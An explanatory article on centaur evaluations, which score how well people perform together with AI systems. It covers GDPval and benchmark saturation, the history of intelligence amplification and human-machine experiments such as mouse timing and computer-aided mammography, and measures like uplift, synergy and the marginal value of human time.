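# Centaur evaluations: scoring AI by how well people perform with it

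## What AI benchmarks measure and what changes when a person is in the test

A centaur evaluation is a test in which a person and an AI system solve a task together through a fixed interface and an evaluator scores the result by a fixed rule. The name comes from "centaur chess", in which a human player works with a computer during the game. Garry Kasparov introduced it years after his 1997 loss to IBM's Deep Blue, according to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024). Most AI tests instead give a model tasks to do alone, score its output, and compare that score with the scores of people who worked without AI. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) calls for evaluators to score people and AI working together, as does an earlier position paper by Haupt and Brynjolfsson, summarized in *UpBench* (2025).

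A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Evaluators test every model under the same conditions and report one number for each, usually the percentage of tasks it got right. If a task has a single right answer, a program can compare the model's answer with a key. A task such as writing a legal memo has no answer key, so evaluators ask experts or another model to grade the memo or to choose the better of two.

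A score of 62% is hard to interpret without a comparison, usually to the scores of other models or of people on the same tasks. Researchers call the people's score the human baseline. A parity benchmark scores an AI working alone and treats human performance as the level to match or beat.

### How "human level" became the finishing line

The habit of testing a machine on its own against a human standard goes back at least to Turing (1950). *Computing machinery and intelligence* replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a parlour game. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, puts typed questions to both, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The test compares the machine with a man at fooling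 the interrogator, and the machine doesn't help anyone in the game do better.

Recent tests still compare AI with people, but on paid work instead of games. The best known is GDPval, which OpenAI announced in September 2025 in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) write in *GDPval*, they took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations within them, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. They then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, who turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request and a finished piece of work, called the deliverable, and takes an expert about seven hours on average.

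Scoring works by blind comparison. On a public subset of 220 tasks, another expert from the same occupation reads the request, looks at two or more unlabelled deliverables and ranks them, which takes over an hour per comparison. The model's headline score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the human professional's. In the first round Claude Opus 4.1 came out best with 47.6%. (The paper's text also speaks of "just over half the tasks", which does not fit that figure.)

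A later conference poster on *GDPval* marks 50% as the "parity line" and puts the top model at roughly 74%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. These figures come from a developer and are partly for its own models. If they are roughly right, the best models went from just under the line to far above it in seven months.

Once models have passed the human baseline on a test, one option is to compare them with each other. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis did this in *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), using GDPval's 220 tasks. It rated Claude Opus 4.6 nearly 150 points above GPT-5.2, which implies that Opus wins about 70% of their matchups. OpenAI has meanwhile moved to an internal GDPval v2 with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that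 the newest model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on that version, but gives no human score. Professionals were included in these tests only as a baseline, and that baseline is now being dropped too.

The research institute Epoch AI observed in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that models matched GDPval's experts soon after the benchmark came out, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. It attributes this to the need for benchmarks to run quickly and regularly, which favours clean, closed tasks over the messy ones that fill a working day. GDPval's own data support this explanation. Its prompts supply the full context of each task, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the job required, which a person usually does in an office.

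### The Turing trap

A more basic objection is that human level is the wrong target. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that an AI that copies what a worker already does lets the employer who owns it replace her. She loses income and, with it, her say in how the firm or the country shares out the gains. If the AI instead complements her by letting her do something she could not do before, she remains indispensable and can bargain for a share. The trap is that people who have lost this bargaining power have no way to regain it. Brynjolfsson thinks that researchers, businesses and governments all lean towards imitation anyway. Researchers find human skills convenient targets because they are already known to be feasible and useful. Managers find it simpler to put a machine into an existing job than to redesign the work, and the US tax code taxes income from capital more lightly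 than income from labour. The essay argues from economic theory and history and does not test any AI system, and Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that complements and substitutes are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Still, the argument gives a reason why the choice of benchmark might affect workers' income and bargaining power.

### Saturation

Benchmarks also wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores lie too close together to tell apart statistically and approach the highest score anyone has observed. Reaching human level is a different matter, since models can go on pulling apart from one another long after they have all passed the human baseline. To put a number on saturation they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, divide the gap by its standard error (roughly, how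 much the gap would wobble with a different draw of questions), and compute

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²).

S lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that the leading models' scores differ by no more than noise. Of the 60 text benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 showed saturation, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. The researchers treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that huge tests don't dominate the calculation. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%. S is then 0.96, or "very high" saturation, but it would be 0.44, or "moderate", if all 400 questions counted. When the researchers counted every question, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order from most to least saturated hardly changed.

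Scores on a single benchmark can rise very fast. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the new model on a second version of the problem set, so part of the increase may come from the change of problems.

People still score far higher than AI models on some tests. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, 522 questions about unspoken cues in pictures and video, people scored 93.1% and the best model 53.6%, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). That gap may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

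### One memo, three scores

Suppose a lawyer has to write a memo on whether a client can leave a lease early, and the memo is scored by how many of the ten relevant legal points it gets right. Suppose also that the lawyer gets seven right without AI (the human-alone score) and the AI gets eight right without the lawyer (the AI-alone score). A parity benchmark compares only these two scores, and by that comparison the AI has outperformed the lawyer. But the client will probably receive a memo that the lawyer wrote with access to the AI, and the score of that memo is the team score.

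If the lawyer knows seven of the ten points and the AI knows eight, how many they know together depends largely on which points each of them misses. If the AI's eight include all seven of the lawyer's, pooling their knowledge gives eight, and the lawyer adds nothing. If the lawyer knows the two points that the AI misses, the pool contains all ten.

Pooling also assumes that the lawyer can recognize a good point when the AI offers one. A lawyer who signs whatever the AI drafts hands in eight points, even if she could have supplied the missing two. A suspicious lawyer who keeps only what she would have written anyway hands in seven and gains nothing for the time she spent on the draft. One who keeps only the points on which she and the AI agree may end up with five. The same two solo scores are therefore compatible with team scores from five to ten, even if neither party changes its behaviour.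 A lawyer who reads a fluent draft first may stop looking for what it leaves out, or she may ask a question that leads to a point neither would have found alone. Finding out which of these happens requires testing the lawyer and the AI together.

In GDPval, a model's large speed advantage nearly disappears once the expert's time to check and redo its work is counted. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time an expert would save by using a model, rather than measuring it in an experiment. An expert needs 404 minutes on average for one of the 220 tasks and about 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produces its attempt in under five minutes, some 90 times faster than the expert, and graders prefer it to the human work 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job herself in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is about 4.5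 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model.

| Model | Wins against the expert | Speed-up, model alone | Speed-up, one try plus review | Speed-up, repeated tries plus review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

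With GPT-4o, the fastest model in the table, the expert would finish later than without any AI. These are not team scores, because the review times come from graders and no expert in this analysis did a job with a model's help. The formula assumes that the expert always recognizes whether the model's work is good enough and that a rejected draft is worthless to her. It also gives every attempt the same odds of success, which Patwardhan and colleagues admit is too harsh, because a professional would correct her prompt and review faster with practice. But the formula is too generous in leaving out the damage from a disastrous error that goes unnoticed. Real experts could therefore do better or worse than 1.12.

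### Where the human number comes from

The human-alone score depends on how many people take the test, how skilled they are, what they are paid, how much time they get and which tools they may use. If the participants are bored or working outside their field, this baseline drops and an AI can look superhuman. In a test of people working with AI, the same weak baseline makes the AI's help look larger than it is.

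In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist drawn from measurement theory. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly, although developers often use them to claim "super-human" results. Akhtar and colleagues left human baselines out of their definition of saturation because such baselines are often unavailable, or different teams measure them in different ways.

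GDPval used vetted, well-paid professionals and was far more careful than most benchmarks, but its human data still has weaknesses. With only one human deliverable per task, it cannot show how much good lawyers differ. The experts reported their own working times, though reviewers checked them. Two human graders agree 71% of the time, and when new experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings put the model's work ahead. Averaging over 220 tasks reduces much of this noise, but a judgment on a single memo is unreliable.

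### Random assignment and the control group

Even a careful baseline does not show whether AI helped anyone. If a law firm finds that lawyers who use AI write better memos than those who do not, the AI may be the reason. But the lawyers most eager to use it may have been better lawyers already, or may have used it only for easy cases.

Random assignment removes that doubt. The experimenter chooses at random which lawyers get the AI. Those who work without it are the control group, and their memos show what the others would probably have written without it. Random assignment spreads talent, age and enthusiasm roughly evenly over both groups, along with traits that nobody thought to record. If the groups' average scores then differ by more than chance can explain, the AI caused the difference.

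Luck can explain less as the groups get larger. If six lawyers are split at random into two groups of three, the three best will land in the same group one time in ten. With six hundred lawyers, a split that lopsided is practically impossible.

The control group can use other tools, such as a search engine or last year's model, in which case the trial measures what the new system adds to those. Experimenters can also randomize by task, so that each lawyer writes some memos with AI and others without it and serves as her own comparison. The memos have to be different because she would remember one she had already written. GDPval has a human baseline but no control group. Its professionals supplied finished work to compare with the models' output, and nobody was randomly assigned to work with or without a model's help.

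## Earlier attempts to measure how much machines help people

Researchers compared people working with and without machines decades before language models existed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* places centaur evaluations in this older tradition, whose aim was to build machines that make people more capable instead of imitating them. Early writers in the tradition mostly offered arguments, and careful measurement came later.

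### Amplifying intelligence

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a machine that would increase people's power to think, as the steam engine had increased their power to lift. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from the possible ones. For example, a child who doodles for long enough will write a true equation, but discarding the false ones takes mathematical training. Ashby concluded that a machine must amplify selection to amplify intelligence, and that it can do so if a small choice by a person sets off a larger one.

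Ashby gives the example of a man who needs a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. He picks Green, a choice between two options, or one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, so the man's one-bit choice has produced a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits.

This measures the help by how much searching the helper does, so the gain is just as large if Green is a bad plumber. Ashby's proposed machine also left little for a partner to do, because it would search for a solution automatically once its designer had built it and connected it to the problem.

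### Licklider's working hours

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of what he did during the hours he counted as work. Licklider (1960) reports in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on "getting into a position to think". He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the data before he could read off the answer in a few seconds.

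If a computer had done all of that 85% instantly, he would have finished the same work in 15% of the time, or 6.7 times faster. Licklider did not make this calculation, which gives at best an upper limit on the speedup. He was his own only subject, called the sampling inadequate, and kept less of a record when record-keeping threatened to become his main activity. Like the estimate of time saved in GDPval, the figure comes from watching someone work alone. It also assumes that he would have done the same work with a computer, but Licklider admitted that he often chose projects by whether the clerical labour was feasible, so he might have chosen different ones.

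He proposed that people set goals, form hypotheses and judge results while computers calculate, plot and test models against data. But he expected that in many operations the two contributions would blend so completely that nobody could separate them neatly. For instance, a computer might suggest the course of action that the person's intuition already favoured.

### Engelbart's brick

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, argued that researchers should try to improve a whole system, made up of a trained person and the person's tools, language and methods. "Language" here includes the concepts a person thinks with as well as the words and symbols for them. Engelbart held that a change in one part can alter all the others. He imagined a writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts, much as a word processor does.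 Besides typing a memo faster, its user could write down her thoughts in any order and rearrange them afterwards, so the machine would also change her method of writing. Because no existing theory could predict how such a system would perform as a whole, he concluded that improving it would require experiments.

Douglas Engelbart tested a worse version of an existing tool because the tools he had in mind did not exist yet. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and wrote the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) reports that the sentence took seven seconds on a typewriter, 20 seconds with an ordinary pencil, and 42 seconds in large script with the brick attached. The brick also made the writing less precise, and writing the passage twice tired the hand.

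The design is sound in principle. Each person writes the same sentence with both tools, so the difference in time measures what the ordinary pencil contributes. But the test used only one sentence, and the report does not give the number of writers. The writers had also used pencils since childhood and had never written with a brick, so some of the extra 22 seconds reflects lack of practice. In a trial that compares a familiar way of working with a brand-new AI tool, lack of practice instead understates what the new tool contributes.

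### Timing the mouse

Engelbart's group soon ran a proper experiment to find out which device was best for pointing at text on a screen. English, Engelbart and Berman (1967) compared a light pen, a joystick, a tracking arm called the Grafacon, a lever worked with the knee, and a device of their own called the mouse. Eight people who knew the group's computer system practised briefly with each device before the test, while three newcomers started without practice. The knee lever came too late for the experienced group's main trials.

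When a target appeared, the participant pressed the space bar, reached for the device with the same hand, moved the pointer to the target and pressed a button. The computer recorded the time to reach the device separately from the time to move the pointer and select. Each experienced participant selected 32 targets of each of two sizes with every device, then went through the devices again in reverse order. Each started with a different device. This kept practice and fatigue from favouring any device. To account for mistakes, the researchers multiplied the average time by 1 + 0.3e, where e is the error rate, because correcting a mistake took about 30% as long as a selection.

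Experienced users were fastest and most accurate with the mouse. Beginners did better with the light pen and the knee lever, which they did not have to reach for. English and colleagues concluded that designers cannot judge such devices by their appeal to beginners. They declined to name a best device because too much depended on the details of each one and on the system around it, but the group's later paper *Design Considerations* put the mouse "ahead of all of its competitors".

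A second experiment showed how much a comparison between devices depends on practice. Card, English and Burr (1978), in *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys*, trained students for four to six hours on each device and analysed the results of four of the students. A test that stopped after the first block of 20 trials would have found practically no difference between the mouse and the joystick, whose fitted pointing times were 2.20 and 2.19 seconds. But the mouse times fell faster with practice, in proportion to N^−0.13, where N is the number of the block, compared with N^−0.08 for the joystick. By block 60 the fitted curves give 1.29 seconds for the mouse and 1.58 for the joystick.

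Card and colleagues could also predict the time for a movement from its geometry, using Fitts's law, an established formula for hand movements. For the mouse they found

T = 1.03 + 0.096 × log₂(D/S + 0.5) seconds,

where D is the distance to the target and S the target's size. A character 0.246 cm wide at a distance of 8 cm should take 1.51 seconds, plus 0.36 to reach the mouse, or 1.87 in all. The 1967 experiment had measured 1.93. For five-letter words the prediction was 1.66 seconds and the measurement 1.68. The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because Card and colleagues had to assume the distance and character size in the earlier test.

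Card, Moran and Newell (1980), in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, extended this approach from single movements to whole editing tasks. They predicted how long a task would take by breaking it into small actions and adding up a standard time for each. Deleting a word might take 1.35 seconds to prepare mentally, 0.4 to move a hand to the mouse, 1.1 to point, 0.2 to click, 0.4 to return to the keyboard and 0.2 to press a key, for a total of 3.65 seconds. In their experiments the typical prediction error was about 21%. The model applies to experts who already know which steps to take and make no mistakes, and it assumes that the computer responds to each command the same way every time.

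### People and alarms

Unlike a mouse, an alarm helps people by detecting events, and it can be wrong. Engineers describe an alarm by its hit rate, the share of real events it reports, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it reports. Lowering the alarm's threshold raises both. Signal detection theory therefore separates the threshold from the sensitivity, d′, which is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average reading when something is wrong and when nothing is.

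Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied this theory to the alarm and its operator as a single two-stage detector. They showed that the best threshold for the alarm alone may be a bad one for the pair, because the operator has limited time to check its alerts.

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 readings from a machine signal a real fault. A sensitive alarm catches all five but also goes off for 5% of the harmless readings, so about 50 of its 55 alarms are false. An operator who has time to check only half of the alarms, picked at random, will find two or three faults. A stricter alarm misses one fault but gives only five false alarms. The operator can check all nine of its alarms and find four faults, so she does better with the stricter alarm even though it detects fewer faults on its own.

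The theory also gives a ceiling for how well a person and an alarm can do together. If their errors are independent and the person gives each source the right weight, the team's sensitivity is

d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(alarm)²).

A person with a sensitivity of 1.5 and an alarm with a sensitivity of 2.0 could together reach 2.5. This maximum is usually lower if they tend to miss the same faults, much as the lawyer gained little from an AI that knew the same legal points.

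People often rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called the first misuse, as when people fail to monitor the automation, and the second disuse, as when they neglect or switch off automation that would help. Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse. The lawyer who signs whatever the AI drafts is misusing it, and the one who ignores the good points it makes is disusing it. The same software can therefore help one person and harm another.

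### Computer-aided mammography

Breast-cancer screening tested these ideas on a large scale. In computer-aided detection, a radiologist first reads a mammogram, software then marks suspicious areas, and the radiologist looks again before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. The software looked promising when researchers tested it by itself. In *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (2000), Warren Burhenne and colleagues ran it on 115 mammograms on which radiologists had missed a cancer. Reviewers thought all 115 had warranted a recall. The software marked the cancer in 89 of them, or 77%.

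The marks that computer-aided detection software made on mammograms could help a woman only if her radiologist acted on them. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined about 429,000 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study.

| Measure | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
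| Cancers that radiologists caught | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Chance could easily explain the differences in the first and last rows. The fall in the middle row was real and meant about 30 more needless recalls for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by nearly 20%. Since only about one woman in 200 had cancer, nearly all the marks radiologists saw were on healthy tissue, and each gave them a reason to look again.

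Nobody had assigned the software at random, seven facilities is a small sample, and the radiologists may have needed more time to get used to the software. Later data make that last explanation less convincing. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined some 625,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without the software. Among those who worked both ways, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high when they used the software.

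Other ways of using software have worked better. British screening programmes normally have two people read each mammogram. Gilbert and colleagues (2008), in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, found that one reader with software caught 198 of 227 cancers and two readers caught 199, although the single reader recalled slightly more women. In a Swedish trial that randomized 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used newer AI to mark images and decide which ones needed a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* reports that the AI group had 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and needed 44% fewer readings. The software had improved since Fenton's study, but its role had also changed, so the trial does not show how much each change contributed.

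### A partner that could do the whole task

Evaluators can still use the methods from these experiments: fixed tasks, a balanced order of conditions, separate measures of time and error, and testing both before and after practice. But a mouse cannot edit a document by itself, so English and colleagues had no machine-alone score to consider and only had to find which device helped people most. When an AI can write a lawyer's entire memo, she may do better with it than without it and still do worse than the AI would have done alone. Centaur chess players ran into this problem as chess programs improved.

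The mouse also stayed the same while Card's students learned to use it. Lehman's study was published six years after its last mammogram. AI models change much faster, as the GDPval scores show, so a trial of even a few months might produce results for a model that the participants no longer use.

Licklider expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking. Until then, he thought, people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances for a fairly long time. Based on an Air Force study group's forecast, he allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

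## The parts of a team evaluation and the quantities it yields

To test how well a lawyer and an AI work on a memo together, an evaluator must decide which lawyer takes part, what she and the AI can each see and do, and what counts as a good result. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page on Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project, these decisions define the three required parts of a centaur evaluation: the human, the interface and the scoring rule. An evaluator can also keep transcripts of what the person and the AI wrote to each other.

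### The human, the interface and the scoring rule

To specify the human, evaluators state who takes part and how much training that person gets beforehand. They can recruit from a pool of crowd workers, let each competing team bring its own person, or use a program to simulate a person. If a developer enters its most practised user, that user's skill raises the developer's score. Assigning people to models at random prevents this.

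The interface determines how the person and the AI collaborate and who submits the answer. A lawyer might chat with the AI while she writes, or receive a finished draft to edit. This choice can determine whether the AI helps. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* cites a 2024 study of creative work in which Chen and Chan found that non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their writing. When the model wrote most of the text, experts did worse because they anchored on its draft. A team score therefore applies only to a model with a particular interface, and the same model might score quite differently with another.

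If the score counts only correct legal points, a lawyer who finds them in twenty minutes scores the same as one who takes all day. Evaluators can limit the lawyer's time and the AI's tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), or they can deduct points for using more of either.

Transcripts help explain a result. If the memo lacks an important point, the transcript shows whether the AI never raised it or the lawyer deleted it. The first failure calls for a better model, while the second may call for a better way of presenting the AI's suggestions. Other users can also learn from the transcripts of successful teams.

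### Finding tasks and participants

Evaluators can let human-AI teams take an existing benchmark. Haupt and Brynjolfsson call this a "centaurized" evaluation, and it is easier to start with because the tasks and marking scheme already exist. But tasks written for a model working alone, such as GDPval's, which supply the full context, may leave a human partner little to do. And if the model alone already gets 98% of the answers right, a partner can raise the score by at most two percentage points.

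Tasks built for teams can resemble real work more closely. In a legal task, for example, the designer could give the client's history only to the lawyer, so that the AI has to ask for it. A model that asks good questions would then do better than one that guesses. A prompt containing all the facts would hide that difference.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists three existing channels for running such tests. The first is crowd-work platforms, which supply participants under controlled conditions, with the same interface, time limit and token budget for everyone. In Haupt and Brynjolfsson's simplest design, many people solve a writing or coding task with different models, and researchers compare the outcomes. The second is A/B tests, in which a company gives users of a deployed product different models and logs the results. These tests capture real work, but a company will rarely switch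 the AI off for some customers, so it learns which model is better but not how much either one helps compared with no AI. The third is a competition with a leaderboard for human-AI teams. Competitors have a strong incentive to find good ways of working with a model, but a team may win simply because it had the best person. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own evaluations are still in preparation.

### A production function for a person and a model

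Economists describe a factory by its production function, which gives the output for every combination of capital and labour. Haupt and Brynjolfsson apply the idea to a person working with model *i*:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

The score is Y = f(K, L), where K is the number of tokens or the amount of computation the model may use and L is minutes of human time. An evaluator can measure values of f without knowing an equation for it. For example, testing three token budgets with each of three time limits gives nine values.

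A particular choice of K and L is an operating point, say 100,000 tokens and 60 minutes. Three scores describe what happens there:

- human-alone score = f(0, L)
- AI-alone score = fᵢ(K, 0)
- team score = fᵢ(K, L)

The human-alone score has no subscript because it doesn't depend on the model. The AI-alone score still involves some human work, despite its zero. The LessWrong post *cyborg evals* points out that somebody has to write the prompt and build the software that lets a model act, and may improve both after seeing the model fail. Evaluators have to decide whether to count that time towards L.

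Subtracting the scores from one another gives the quantities that team evaluations report:

- uplift = fᵢ(K, L) − f(0, L)
- AI benefit = fᵢ(K, L) − fᵢ(K, 0)
- synergy = fᵢ(K, L) − max{f(0, L), fᵢ(K, 0)}

Uplift is how much better the team performs than the person alone, and AI benefit is how much better it performs than the AI alone. Either can be negative. Synergy compares the team with whichever member performs better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses the same definition of synergy and calls a positive uplift "human augmentation".

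### Models P and Q

Suppose a person scores 40 out of 100 in an hour without AI. Model P scores 30 alone and 65 with her help. Model Q scores 70 alone and 72 with her help.

| Quantity | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Human-alone score | 40 | 40 |
| AI-alone score | 30 | 70 |
| Team score | 65 | 72 |
| Uplift | 25 | 32 |
| AI benefit | 35 | 2 |
| Synergy | 25 | 2 |

Q has the higher team score and uplift, while P has the higher AI benefit and synergy. A firm that will employ the person anyway should buy Q, because she scores seven points higher with Q than with P. If the firm is deciding whether an hour of her work is worth paying for, it should look at the AI benefit, which is the number of points she adds to the AI's score (35 for P and only two for Q). P's high synergy is not a reason to buy it, since Q alone scores higher than P does with her help.

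Uplift and team score always rank models in the same order if the people and tasks are the same, because uplift subtracts the same 40 from every team score. Uplift also measures the improvement over working without AI. Synergy always equals the smaller of uplift and AI benefit. For P that is uplift, because the person scores higher alone than P does, and for Q it is AI benefit, so Q's developer could raise its synergy by making Q worse at working alone.

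Real experiments produce the same disagreement. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in pictures, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 | 9 |

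The AI produced more uplift on hotel reviews than on bird-watching, but the people in the hotel task would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers. The bird-watchers and the AI scored higher together than either did alone. A model's ability to do a job is also partly different from its ability to help someone else do it. In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found only a modest correlation between model rankings on these two abilities.

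Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift is a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If only a doctor may make the diagnosis, the software's score without her is of limited practical interest. Where full automation is allowed, most people who praise human-AI teams assume that the team beats both the person and the AI, since otherwise the better of the two could do the work alone.

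Many experiments cannot test that assumption because nobody ran the AI by itself. The automated meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* (2026) collected 1,955 comparisons between teams and people working alone, but only 171, about 9%, also had an AI-alone score, so synergy is unknown for the rest.

Positive synergy does not prove that the two improved each other's work, either. Suppose half the test questions are about contracts and half are about tax. The person averages 80 on contracts and 0 on tax, which makes 40 overall, and P averages 0 on contracts and 60 on tax, which makes 30. If she answers every contract question and P answers every tax question, they score 70 without communicating, which is more than the 65 they reached together. An evaluator can spot this by reporting scores for each type of question, but not from a single average.

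### Changing the operating point

All the figures for P and Q so far are for one hour of human time. The next table extends the invented example to other time limits and keeps the token budget the same.

| Human minutes | Person alone | Team with P | Team with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 15 | 15 | 42 | 71 |
| 60 | 40 | 65 | 72 |
| 120 | 50 | 80 | 74 |

The team with P leads by six points when the limit is two hours, but the team with Q leads by seven when it is one hour. The ranking by uplift also reverses. P's uplift is 30 against Q's 24 at two hours, and 25 against Q's 32 at one hour. This could happen if P responds well to corrections, which take time, while Q does nearly everything itself. A leaderboard that reports results for only one time limit could therefore mislead a buyer whose staff have more or less time than the test allowed.

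The marginal value of human time, written ∂fᵢ/∂L, is the gain in score from one more minute. Over the second hour, it averages 15/60, or 0.25 points a minute, with P and only 0.03 with Q. One extra point takes four minutes of the person's time with P and half an hour with Q. Between the 15th and 60th minute, the average with P was 0.51, so the second hour adds less than the first. Most tasks probably show some decline, if only because the score has a maximum.

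The marginal value of computation, ∂fᵢ/∂K, is the gain from one more token. If another 100,000 tokens raised P's team score by five points, 1,000 tokens would be worth 0.05 points, and a minute of human time would be worth as much as 5,000 tokens. The post *cyborg evals* calls this ratio the "exchange rate" between human and AI labour. Its example is two compilers, programs that translate code into a form a machine can run. Anthropic had a group of AI agents build one with little supervision, and the engineer Paul Biggar built the other with Claude Code in one to two weeks, which he thinks would have taken him at least two years alone. But the compilers were for different languages, and to measure an exchange rate, evaluators would have to vary human time and computation on the same task.

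They would also have to record how many tokens each team used, because that depends partly on what the person says. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Tasks to Turns*, studied this by saving the state of a job before a human instruction and again after the work that followed it. The researchers had an AI finish the job from each saved state without further help, and compared the final quality and the tokens it still needed. If the AI needs 40,000 tokens from the earlier state and 20,000 from the later one, the ratio of later to earlier is 0.5.

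In 409 of 506 such comparisons, drawn from 85 sessions with real users, the final quality was identical, but the remaining token use rose in some cases and fell in others. With simulated guidance on code repair, 62.6% of the equal-quality pairs needed over 20% fewer tokens from the later state, but 19.6% needed over 20% more. An evaluation that recorded only quality would have missed these differences. Wang and colleagues stress that the differences do not show what the instructions themselves caused, because the AI also worked between the two saved states. That work uses tokens too, so the job as a whole in the example may not have used fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues also keep human minutes and tokens as separate quantities.

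### Time saved and output gained

Experimenters often report how much faster people work with AI. In the production function, this is how far L can fall with the score Y held fixed, whereas uplift is how far Y rises with L held fixed. The two can differ greatly. The person in the example needs an hour to score 40 alone. If P's team score rises evenly between the rows of the table, she can reach 40 with P in 12.5 minutes, which makes her 4.8 times faster. But if she works the full hour with P, she scores 65, only 1.6 times her score alone.

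Another difference appears when AI speeds up only part of a job. Tom Cunningham of METR works through the economics in a draft, *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026). Suppose a lawyer spends a tenth of her eight-hour day, or 48 minutes, checking citations, and AI makes this five times faster. She saves about 38 minutes, or 8% of her day. If every memo needs the same amount of citation-checking, she can write 8.7% more memos in the same hours (480/441.6 ≈ 1.087).

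At the other extreme, checked citations might be just as valuable to her firm as anything else she produces. She would then do nothing but check citations, and her output would rise fivefold. In general, if s is the share of time that the sped-up task took before and β is the speed-up, the ratio of new to old output lies between

1 / ((1 − s) + s/β) and β.

Where it falls depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, ε, and if it is constant the ratio is

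((1 − s) + s·β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1)).

For the lawyer, an ε of 0.5 gives a gain of 12%, an ε close to 1 gives 17.5%, and an ε of 2 gives 40%. The same 38 minutes can therefore yield very different amounts of extra output. These figures assume that she works as long as before and divides her time sensibly. If she goes home early instead, the firm gets no extra output, though she may be better off.

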